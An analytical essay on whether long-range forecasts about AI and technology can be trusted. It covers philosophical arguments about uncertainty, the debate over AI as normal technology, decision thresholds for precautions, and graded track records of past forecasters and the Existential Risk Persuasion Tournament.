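In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper gave a more general argument against predicting the distant future. As Mises Wire explains it, the growth of knowledge influences history, and nobody can predict that growth by rational methods, so nobody can predict the course of history.

His reason is almost a matter of logic. "[W]e cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", he wrote, in a passage quoted in *Can we predict the future course of history?*. For example, anyone in 1957 who could have explained in detail how the internet would work would already have invented it.

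Popper's argument rules out predicting the content of a discovery, but not estimating how often discoveries will be made. A patent office can forecast the number of applications it will receive next year without knowing what anyone will invent. Likewise, the forecasters who gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem in 2026 did not need to know the proof. Their estimate may have been too low, but Popper's argument does not show that they were wrong to make one.

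People can sometimes foresee an invention's effects too. Someone in 1950 could work out that a machine able to do all of a clerk's tasks cheaply would threaten clerks' jobs, without knowing how to build it. But some of AI's effects depend on knowledge that nobody has yet. For example, controlling superintelligent AI may require a method that researchers haven't found, and nobody can fully describe that method before finding it. A forecaster can still estimate the chance that someone finds it in time, but a good estimate requires knowing how often researchers have solved comparable problems by a deadline, and people will disagree about which problems are comparable.

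Popper's argument applies equally to anyone who is sure that researchers will solve the problem.

### Knight and Keynes on uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). A champagne maker doesn't know which bottles will burst, but he knows roughly what share will, so he can treat the breakages as an ordinary cost. Someone starting a new kind of business has no such figures.

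John Maynard Keynes drew a similar line in his 1937 article *The General Theory of Employment*, where he called knowledge of the future "fluctuating, vague and uncertain". SUERF's *Radical Uncertainty* quotes his examples. A game of roulette was not uncertain in his sense, and the weather was only moderately so. But he thought nobody had a scientific basis for calculating probabilities about whether there would be a European war, what copper would cost in twenty years or when a new invention would become obsolete. "We simply do not know," he wrote. Questions about what AI will do to society by 2050 are clearly of the same kind as his questions about copper and the invention.

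Dow (2019) explains in *Risk and uncertainty* that Keynes regarded uncertainty as a matter of degree, and he didn't conclude that all guesses about such things are equally good. People can have better or worse grounds for a belief, depending on how much evidence they have and whether several lines of reasoning support it. In Keynes's terms, a 50% forecast of heads has more weight if the forecaster has examined the coin. His objection applies to people who treat a 10% chance of extinction as having the same weight as a 10% chance of a car accident.

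Keynes also recognised that people have to act without knowing what will happen. In the same article he observed that practical people overlook their ignorance and behave as if they had multiplied each advantage and disadvantage by its probability and added up the results. Knight likewise thought that a businessman makes the best estimate he can and then judges how far to trust it. When Keynes wrote his article, Britain was already rearming without having calculated the probability of war, and the war came in 1939.

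### Adoption as the limit

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, describes the future they expect. They call AI "normal" because they think it is like electricity or the internet. They expect it to change a great deal, but they also expect people to remain in control of it and its large economic effects to take decades.

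Before AI can have those effects, researchers must invent new methods, companies must turn them into products, people must start using the products, and organisations must rearrange their work around them. Each step takes time. For example, factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, which also meant hiring and training workers differently.

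Learning from experience can be slow too. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades because developers could not let them learn from crashes. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, also by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that even AI that improves its own design could not remove such obstacles, because they lie outside the AI. Neither a breakthrough in what AI can do nor a disappointing new model should therefore change anyone's mind about their thesis.

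Evidence on the speed of adoption supports more than one conclusion. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) states that 40% of American employees use AI at work, up from 20% in 2023, and that the internet took about five years to spread as far as AI did in two. But using AI occasionally is different from depending on it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Sarma and colleagues add that the lack of a clear effect on national productivity could mean that adoption is slow, or that companies are still making changes that will raise productivity later.

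The AI Futures Project replies that the most eager users determine how quickly AI is adopted. A hospital may take years to approve an AI system, but in one study 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. The group also suggests that slow learning is a weakness of current AI rather than an unavoidable limit, since teenagers learn to drive within months. Both sides can cite the doctors as evidence, however, because a doctor can quickly start checking treatment plans with a chatbot while her hospital still works as it did before.

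By late 2026 the argument had shifted towards removing the obstacles. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They criticise people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle, among whom they include many AI company heads and some of the industry's harshest critics. They also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them. For example, AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to know whether regulators could safely speed up the trials.

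They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and plan to measure how close AI is to automating AI research. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on work that is easy to check, where it is improving rapidly, and its performance on open-ended work.

This view is also a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their 2025 essay describes what they consider the median outcome, but they give no probabilities, so nobody can score it. They have a reference class, earlier general-purpose technologies, but it contains only a few cases, and they and their critics disagree about whether AI belongs in it. They think social effects are harder to predict than technical progress. As evidence, they cite a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo that was remarkably accurate about AI technology up to 2026 but mostly wrong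 about its effects on society. The same difficulty is a reason to be cautious about their own prediction, which is mainly about society.

They did make one testable prediction, that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting political events such as elections. The prediction has held so far, but only narrowly, because the best bots on Metaculus have almost caught up with professional forecasters.

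### When a precaution is worth its cost

A government doesn't always need an accurate probability to make a good decision. Suppose a precaution costs a fraction *c* of the possible loss and removes a fraction *r* of the risk. If *p* is the probability of the loss, the precaution is worth its cost when

*p* × *r* > *c*, or *p* > *c*/*r*

If the precaution costs 0.1% of the possible loss and removes a tenth of the risk, its expected benefit exceeds its cost whenever the risk is above 1%. The table gives amounts as shares of the possible loss.

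| Probability of the loss | Expected loss avoided | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.1% | −0.099% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 2% | 0.1% | 1.9% |

Two people who put the risk at 2% and 20% don't need to settle their disagreement before deciding on this precaution, because both estimates are high enough to justify it. They would need to settle it if their estimates were 0.01% and 10%, because only the higher estimate would justify the precaution.

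The precaution would be worth buying at the 3% risk estimated by the tournament's median AI expert, but not at the median superforecaster's 0.38%. If engineers could make it remove half the risk for the same price, the threshold would fall to 0.2%, and it would be worth buying at either estimate. It may therefore be easier to reach agreement by improving a precaution than by improving the forecasts.

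An expensive precaution requires more confidence in the probability estimate. If a precaution costs 1% of the possible loss and removes a tenth of the risk, it is worth taking only if the probability of that loss is above 10%, so the dispute between 2% and 20% matters. Stopping AI development altogether might cost far more than 1% of the possible loss.

Policymakers also have to estimate how well the precaution works. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nobody can be sure whether some AI policies would reduce the danger or increase it. Suppose the original precaution has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by a tenth and a 40% chance of raising it by a tenth. On average it removes only 2% of the risk, so the threshold rises from 1% to 5%. A government could estimate the risk well and still choose badly because it misjudged the policy's effect.

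A reader who commented on the 2024 essay raised another problem. A forecast of extinction already includes a guess about what people will do to prevent it. If forecasters say 1% because they expect governments to take precautions, a government that treats that number as a reason to skip the precautions has misunderstood the forecast. Analysts can estimate the risk from asteroids by assuming that nobody would try to deflect one, but it is much harder to imagine AI development without safety work, because companies also try to make their products controllable for commercial reasons.

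### Policies for many futures

Under deep uncertainty, a government can look for policies that do reasonably well in many possible futures instead of the policy that is best in the most likely one. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. These policies include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, mandatory reporting of AI failures and more technical expertise in government. The AI Futures Project expects a far more dangerous future but supports several of the same measures, and it calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies".

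Experts disagree about whether to restrict access to powerful AI. Restrictions might help people contain a superintelligence, but they would also concentrate power in a few companies. The table compares three policies, using invented losses on a scale from 0 to 100. "Resilience" means preparing society to withstand harm from AI, for example by strengthening hospitals' defences against hackers.

| Policy | Loss if AI is like earlier technologies | Loss if AI becomes hard to control |
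|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 0 | 100 |
| Resilience | 2 | 80 |
| Restrictions on powerful AI | 20 | 40 |

With these numbers, resilience has the lowest expected loss if the chance that AI becomes hard to control is between about 9% and 31%. Below that range it's better to do nothing, and above it to impose restrictions. A government that wants to limit the worst possible loss would choose restrictions without using any probabilities. But it would still rely on guesses about the losses, which are no easier to verify than the probabilities.

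Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the 40 in the last row. They think restrictions could make a catastrophe more likely, partly because defenders need powerful AI to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. If restrictions led to a loss of 90 instead of 40, resilience would be the better choice in both futures, so the probability would not matter. Much of the dispute is about what restrictions would achieve, which a better estimate of extinction risk wouldn't resolve.

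Their later essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that restrictions would delay the spread of dangerous abilities by only a few months, because models that anyone can download are not far behind the best ones. The main techniques for building AI are widely known, whereas nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Kapoor and Narayanan would use the time to prepare, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA so that nobody can easily buy the parts of a dangerous virus. They admit that the US government has done little of this so far. A government that rejects restrictions and then neglects resilience has in effect chosen the option in the first row of the table.

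A government could also wait for better evidence. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further observations soon resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor call such a risk "speculative" because research may show that it is really zero, and they think the risk of an AI takeover is also speculative. The AI Futures Project answers with the example of Covid. In early March 2020, some people thought a severe pandemic was too uncertain to act on because the prediction depended on unproven assumptions. By the time the proof arrived, it was too late to prepare.

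Waiting made sense for the asteroid because astronomers had seven years and knew which observations would show whether it would hit Earth, whereas governments had weeks to respond to Covid. Governments will have time to learn from early AI accidents if AI's effects take decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but they may not have that time if AI soon starts to improve itself.

### Very small probabilities and very large losses

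Comparing a precaution's cost with its expected benefit can also produce absurd results. Suppose a precaution costs $100 billion and removes a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe valued at $1 quadrillion. It is worth the money if the risk is above 0.1%. If someone then counts the loss as a billion times larger, because extinction would also prevent the lives of countless future people, the threshold drops to one in a trillion. Nobody can distinguish a real one-in-a-trillion risk from an invented one, so this reasoning could be used to justify spending $100 billion on a precaution against any imagined way for humanity to end.

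Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs anything they would give up in life by believing. The same reasoning can support opposite policies equally well. Someone else could invent a one-in-a-trillion chance that the precaution dooms humanity, perhaps by delaying an AI that would have stopped a plague, and demand that the government spend $100 billion to block the precaution.

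The objection to acting on tiny probabilities is strong when the chance of disaster is one in a trillion, but it doesn't apply to most published estimates of the danger from AI. A 1% chance of killing everyone alive today amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, not counting future people. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a real risk of that size would justify drastic action, which is why they want anyone who gives a 1% estimate to show how they arrived at it.

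## How past long-range technology predictions turned out

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in the newspaper and disagreed. Soon afterwards he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If an atom struck by one neutron released two, those could strike two more atoms, and the energy would multiply. Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor nine years later.

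People usually tell this story to show that experts can't foresee what technology will do, even though Szilard, who was also an expert, did foresee it. In a 2019 review of long-range forecasting for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser found that most arguments on the subject are anecdotal in this way. People list the successes or failures that support their view, without showing how many predictions they left out. If people make a thousand predictions and 5% come true by luck, someone could list 50 successes that show no forecasting skill. A fairer test is to choose a set of predictions without regard to how they turned out, then count how many came true.

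### Counting the hits

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel grade the list. According to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016), eight experts gave each forecast 1 or 2 if it had come true, 3 if it might still come true, and 4 or 5 if it was wrong. About 45 of the hundred forecasts averaged 2 or lower, which counted as a pass.

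This rule is less sensible than it sounds because it averages the experts' scores. A forecast that got a 2 from seven experts and a 3 from the eighth failed, although all but one thought it had happened. A forecast could pass with four 1s and four 3s, although half the experts thought it hadn't happened.

The panel rated forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, widespread business computing and satellite broadcasts to people's homes highest. Forecasts of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the lowest rated. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications passed, compared with fewer than half in each of the other fields. Albright attributes the difference to the fact that computers and communications were already getting steadily better and cheaper before 1967 and continued to do so.

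Kahn and Wiener's confidence was a bigger problem than their hit rate. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates, which Muehlhauser takes to mean they expected about that many to come true. If they gave each forecast a 90% chance and 45% came true, their average Brier score was 0.45. Giving every forecast a 50% chance would have earned a better score of 0.25.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) graded about 300 forecasts on the accuracy of their dates. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. For example, a 1990 forecast that a device would appear in 2000 succeeded if the device appeared between 1997 and 2003. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones, according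 to *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018).

Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, expanded that work in 2012 and again found that forecasts based on quantitative data were more accurate than expert opinion. Open Philanthropy then paid her to apply the same 30% rule to forecasts of ten years or more, on subjects from population to energy. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), she checked 435 forecasts from 16 documents and counted 152 successes, or 35%. The table leaves out two methods that had fewer than ten forecasts each.

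| Method | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extending measured trends | 38 of 80 | 48% |
| Describing trends without numbers | 15 of 37 | 41% |
| Models | 41 of 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 40 of 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 10 of 61 | 16% |

These results give only limited support for extrapolating trends in AI over asking experts, because nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation report. The forecasts from measured trends came from three documents, and their success rates ranged from 20% for the United Nations' food agency to 68% for a NASA study of space technology. That gap is wider than the one between trends and experts, so the subject and quality of each document may matter more than the method.

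Mullins also concludes that every method beat a random guess, which would have succeeded 21% of the time. Her test doesn't support this, because it could only have shown that a method was worse than guessing, and failing to show that doesn't prove the method is better. The conclusion is probably still true for most of the methods in the table, because their success rates are too far above 21% to be luck, but expert opinion scored below 21%. The comparison also assumes a guesser who picks dates at random across several decades, which no informed person would do, and Muehlhauser doesn't find it convincing.

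In her results, the success rate barely changed with the length of the forecast. Forecasts of ten years succeeded 34% of the time, those of 11 to 20 years 33%, and longer ones 36%. But the rule for counting a success allows more error in longer forecasts, with a window of six years for a ten-year forecast and 18 years for a 30-year one. The similar rates therefore don't show that people can predict 30 years ahead as well as ten.

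In Mullins's later data, 19 of 58 events that experts predicted had happened at all, compared with 52 of 78 that forecasters predicted from measured trends. This contradicts the earlier conclusion by Fye and colleagues that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when.

### A much higher score

Kott and Perconti's own study is the most encouraging. They took 81 forecasts about military technology in 2020 from five sources published since 1991, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), though not every scientist graded every one. The average grade was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65.

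Kott and Perconti used a more generous rule, counting a forecast as entirely true if a system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in experimental use anywhere in the world. They chose this rule because armies often don't buy a new weapon until they need it, and a technology forecaster shouldn't have to predict wars as well. Mullins uses flying cars to show how much the choice of rule matters. A forecast that they would exist by 2010 came true, but one that they would be commonplace did not.

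They also removed the forecasters' caveats, so an author who had called a weapon possible got as much credit as one who was sure of it. Some forecasts contradicted each other. One source expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft by 2020, while another expected none on the ground or in the air. Military planners also pay for much of the technology they read forecasts about, so some of the forecasts may have been self-fulfilling.

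Kott and Perconti's score rose further, to 81%, when they counted every forecast that was at least half true, and to 89% when they counted those that had pointed to a research direction that still looked promising. A research manager might reasonably care most about the 89%, but that figure doesn't measure how well the forecasts predicted what would exist in 2020.

### Panels of experts

The 1964 RAND report was an early use of the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Japan's government has run large Delphi surveys since 1971, asking scientists and engineers when they expect particular advances over the following decades. When it later checked the early surveys, it found that roughly two-thirds of the predicted advances had happened at least in part, but well under half in full.

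That is far better than RAND's 16%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the Japanese figure includes partial successes and RAND's experts also had to get the date roughly right. Some of the RAND failures were odd. For example, the experts predicted that by 1984 soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon, although the bazooka had been in use since 1942. Mullins's researchers suspected that they had misunderstood the experts.

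In another Delphi study, which had a cleaner design, the organisers described 18 possible developments in mental health care in 1981 and predicted that nine would happen over the next 30 years and nine would not. Thirteen of the 18 predictions had turned out right by 2011. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so the result is probably not luck, but 18 predictions about one profession are limited evidence.

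### Science fiction writers and futurists

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how well thoughtful people predict technology without any special method. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whom he chose because they were famous for their stories and not for being right. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports that, for predictions at least 30 years ahead, Asimov was right 44% of the time, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%.

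In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would read documents and books on their phone screens, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. He also expected cars that floated a foot or two above the ground. Clarke wrote in 1949 that robots would be exploring all over Mars by about 1983. Heinlein predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that they would have conquered it.

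Arb's percentages leave out predictions that were ambiguous or near misses. If all of those count as wrong, Asimov falls to 35%, Clarke to 40% and Heinlein to 28%. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually assumed they looked as far ahead as the same author's dated predictions did on average. Arb also rated the difficulty of each prediction, and the three men differed more on the hard ones. Clarke got 14 of 24 right, Asimov 10 of 21 and Heinlein 1 of 17.

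Karnofsky concludes that the record is "fine", or at least far from hopeless. He had a reason to want that result, since he argues that AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics had told him that long-range predictions never work. But he published the full list of predictions, and Arb offered to pay anyone who found a mistake in the grading.

Professional futurists do much worse under stricter grading. When only predictions that came true as worded count, the physicist Michio Kaku gets about 3% for the first part of his 1997 book *Visions*, and the business writer Patrick Dixon gets about 10% for a book he published in 1998. The graders used different rules on different kinds of prediction, so these scores don't show that novelists are better forecasters than futurists. Arb sometimes gave credit for a statement that something "may well" happen, which a strict grader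 would throw out because it can't be wrong.

### Ray Kurzweil's many scores

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has been predicting accelerating technological progress since the 1980s. He and his admirers say 86% of his predictions were right. Others have put it in single digits.

| Predictions | What counts as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| 147 made since the 1990s | Correct, or late by only a year or two | 86% |
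| The same 147 | Correct | 78% |
| Made in 1999 for 2009 | True or weakly true, according to volunteers | About half |
| Made in 1999 for 2019 | True or weakly true, according to volunteers | About a quarter |
| The same predictions for 2019 | Average grade rounds to "true" | 3% |
| 59 from a list on Wikipedia | True as worded | 7% |

The first two rows rely on grading by his supporters. The rows on 2009 and 2019 leave out predictions that the volunteers couldn't decide, except for the 3%, which is a share of all 105 predictions for 2019.

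The volunteers' grades for the 2019 predictions give different results depending on whether one counts individual grades or averages them for each prediction. About 12% of the grades were "true", but only three predictions had an average that rounded to "true", because one dissenter was often enough to pull a prediction down. About 52% of the grades were "false", but only 30% of the predictions had an average that rounded to "false". Even using the same averages, an admirer could say that only 30% of the predictions were false, and a critic that only 3% were true.

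People also disagree about what predictions are for, and this partly determines how they judge Kurzweil's record. In 1990 he predicted telephones that would translate between languages in the early 2000s. Phones can do this now, about two decades late. A reader who wanted to know what was coming could call that a success, but a company that had spent its money on such phones in 2002 would have gone bankrupt. Karnofsky points out that if AI does transform the world this century, Kurzweil will look prescient but a little early, and if it doesn't, he will look badly wrong.

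### Early predictions about AI

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first AI programs, predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, who had co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

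A computer did beat the best human chess player, as Simon and Newell predicted, but it took four times as long as they expected. Kurzweil predicted in 1990 that it would happen by 2000, and he was right. By 1990 people could extrapolate from decades of computer chess results, whereas Simon and Newell had almost none. This fits Albright's view that forecasters do well when a trend is already established. But nobody in 1965 could measure how close machines were to doing all the work a person could do.

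In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to the 1950s. Over a third of the predictors expected it 15 to 25 years after they wrote. Predictions from 1965 and 2005 can't both be right if each put it 20 years away, so many of these people were wrong whatever happens next. Predicting 20 years ahead is also convenient, because the date is close enough to interest readers but far enough away that the author may have retired by then.

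Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' dates looked just like everyone else's, and many writers repeated this as proof that experts know nothing about when AI will arrive. In 2016 Katja Grace, who later led the survey of 2,778 AI researchers, found that the comparison came from a misread spreadsheet. The column they had read as separating experts from non-experts recorded how each person had arrived at a date, with "expert authority" as one of the possible answers, so an expert who used a detailed model could fall outside that group. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake. The clustering around 20 years doesn't depend on that column, but their data don't support the claim about experts.

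### Why the record teaches less than it seems to

Muehlhauser studied past forecasts to learn how far his organisation could rely on its own, and concluded that he could learn little from them, partly because of their vague wording. The RAND experts predicted in 1964 that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet grew throughout those years, so the decade in which the prediction came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. The experts also expected "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 without saying how accurate these would have to be. They predicted "general immunization" against bacteria and viruses by 2000, which could mean one vaccine against everything or ordinary vaccines for most people.

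Precise forecasts can be hard to check too. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the sources Mullins's team found disagreed, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. Her team could verify only 57% of the forecasts that were clear enough to assess. If all the others had failed, the overall success rate would be 20% instead of 35%, and if all had succeeded, it would be 63%.

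Hardly any of the forecasters said how confident they were, so nobody can measure their calibration. Without a baseline, nobody can tell how hard the forecasts were either. A correct prediction that the world's population will still be above five billion in ten years, for example, shows no skill. Muehlhauser would like to compare old forecasts with a simple poll or a straight-line projection from the same date, but these are rarely available. Kott and Perconti's 76% therefore doesn't necessarily show more skill than Kahn and Wiener's 45%.

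The forecasters had little reason to be accurate. Most long-range studies had no plan for checking their forecasts, and as far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most famous ones ever went back to check. A prediction can sell books or win attention for a cause without being accurate. Forecasters today who expect to be scored may do better than this record suggests. Tetlock's studies avoid most of these faults, but they mainly cover politics and economics.

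Grading rules can also cause a good forecast to be marked wrong. Mullins treated every forecast as a claim about when something would *first* happen. In 1978 someone predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would be registered as employed in 1990. Most people would call that close to the true figure of 58.5%. But the rate had already reached 55% in 1985, just outside the permitted window, so the forecast counted as wrong. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, advises against drawing any major conclusion from it, though he thinks someone could use its collection of forecasts for a better study.

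### Errors that recur

Reviews by Albright, Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti all found that forecasts about computing and information have done better than forecasts about physical things, though each used a different set of forecasts and a different rule for judging them. Albright credits steady trends, while Kott and Perconti call the reasons "far from obvious". It is also unclear whether AI forecasts will do as well. A forecast of computing costs resembles those that succeeded, but Simon's forecast that machines would do any human work was also about computers, and it failed.

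Many people believe that forecasters predict devices correctly but misjudge their effects on society. The usual evidence is anecdotal. Dixon, for instance, correctly saw that phone lines would get cheaper but wrongly concluded that homes would have many of them, and Hinton's prediction about radiologists is a more recent example. Arb's grades can be used to test this belief more systematically, because they separate predictions about what technology could do from predictions about its effects on the economy or culture.

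| Author | Right about what technology could do | Right about its effects |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

All three novelists were less accurate about effects than about technology. Together they were right about 51% of the time on technology and 35% on effects. Mullins also found that economic forecasts did worst of any subject, succeeding only 18% of the time, although more than half of them came from scenarios, a method that did badly in general. Evidence from three novelists and one set of old reports is not conclusive, but it makes it more likely that today's forecasts of AI's abilities will prove more accurate than forecasts of its effects on jobs or governments.

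Overconfidence is harder to establish, since so few forecasters gave probabilities. Kahn and Wiener are the clearest case, but even their confidence had to be inferred by Muehlhauser from two sentences and the odds they gave on a separate list. Karnofsky accepts that past futurists were overconfident, but he thinks overconfident forecasts can still be useful. Someone who gives surprising inventions a 90% chance and is right 45% of the time is worth listening to, as long as the listener doesn't accept the 90% figure.

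The common belief that forecasters expect too much too soon seems to hold only if we count forecasts of things that have not happened. Among forecasts of events that did happen, Fye and colleagues and Mullins both found that forecasts were early about as often as they were late. But 187 of the 423 forecasts in Mullins's main analysis were left out of that comparison because what they predicted had not happened by the time she checked, and most of these were presumably too optimistic.

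None of these reviews counted the inventions that nobody predicted. The graders started from lists of forecasts, so a forecaster who never mentioned the most important technology of the next 30 years lost no marks for it. Kott and Perconti admit this gap in their study, and they consider failing to foresee a technology just as serious as predicting one that never comes. A country that fails to foresee an important new weapon may be surprised when an enemy has it.

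## How recent forecasts about AI have turned out

Since 2021, researchers have collected forecasts about AI that state probabilities and set criteria for judging whether they came true, unlike most of the older technology forecasts. Enough of these can now be judged to show some large errors, although only over periods of about one to three years.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest collection of these forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views about humanity's future could persuade each other, and whether good short-range forecasters hold any particular view of long-run risk. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, though one overview from the institute swaps the two numbers. The experts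 specialised in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general.

Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed the questions separately, and then in mixed teams. Finally, each team read another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded accuracy and persuasive explanations.

At the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100 from any cause, and the median expert gave 6%, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 9% and 20%.

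The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war in percentage points, but the ratios between their estimates were similar for both risks. AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Nuclear experts put the chance of extinction by nuclear war at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. Much of the dispute may therefore be about how easily anything could kill everyone, rather than about AI in particular.

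The experts were not a random sample of their fields. Many members of the effective altruism movement worry about AI, and about 42% of the experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

People's estimates of small probabilities also depend on the format they answer in. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An institute employee expected the effect to be weaker among tournament participants, who had thought about the subject before or were used to probabilities, but nobody had tested that. Even an effect a thousandth as large could change experts' estimates by a factor of a thousand.

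### Four months of debate

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side changed the other's views much during the discussion, even though participants had a financial incentive to share their best arguments. They suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially on distant questions, where they would not soon be shown to be wrong. As support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

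The first finding has a more charitable explanation, because someone who fears AI systems that don't exist yet has no reason to make alarming forecasts about the next two years. The second is harder to excuse, because participants misjudged other people's opinions and could have corrected the mistake by reading what their teammates wrote.

The institute also found that participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. Well-informed people may worry less, but the finding may also partly reflect that most participants weren't very worried. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so anyone whose views are near the middle of the group has an advantage in predicting the others' forecasts.

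Some participants blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting his own reasoning by the time they came. He also recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics. Another thought written comment threads were unsuited to such complicated subjects and wished the teams could have talked by phone or video. The tournament is therefore good evidence that written debate among near-strangers doesn't resolve this disagreement, but weaker evidence that no form of debate could resolve it.

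### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Four of those were about how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The table gives the Forecasting Research Institute's calculations of the average probabilities each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students | 9.3% | 21.4% |
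| Score on MMLU, exam questions in dozens of subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Forecasts of 2.3% and 8.6% on that question therefore have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, where lower is better. Both are far worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

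The experts did less badly than the superforecasters, giving each outcome between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability. If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply these ratios to get about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better. But all four depended on how fast language models improved. If they should be counted as a single outcome, the evidence favours the experts by a factor of only two to four.

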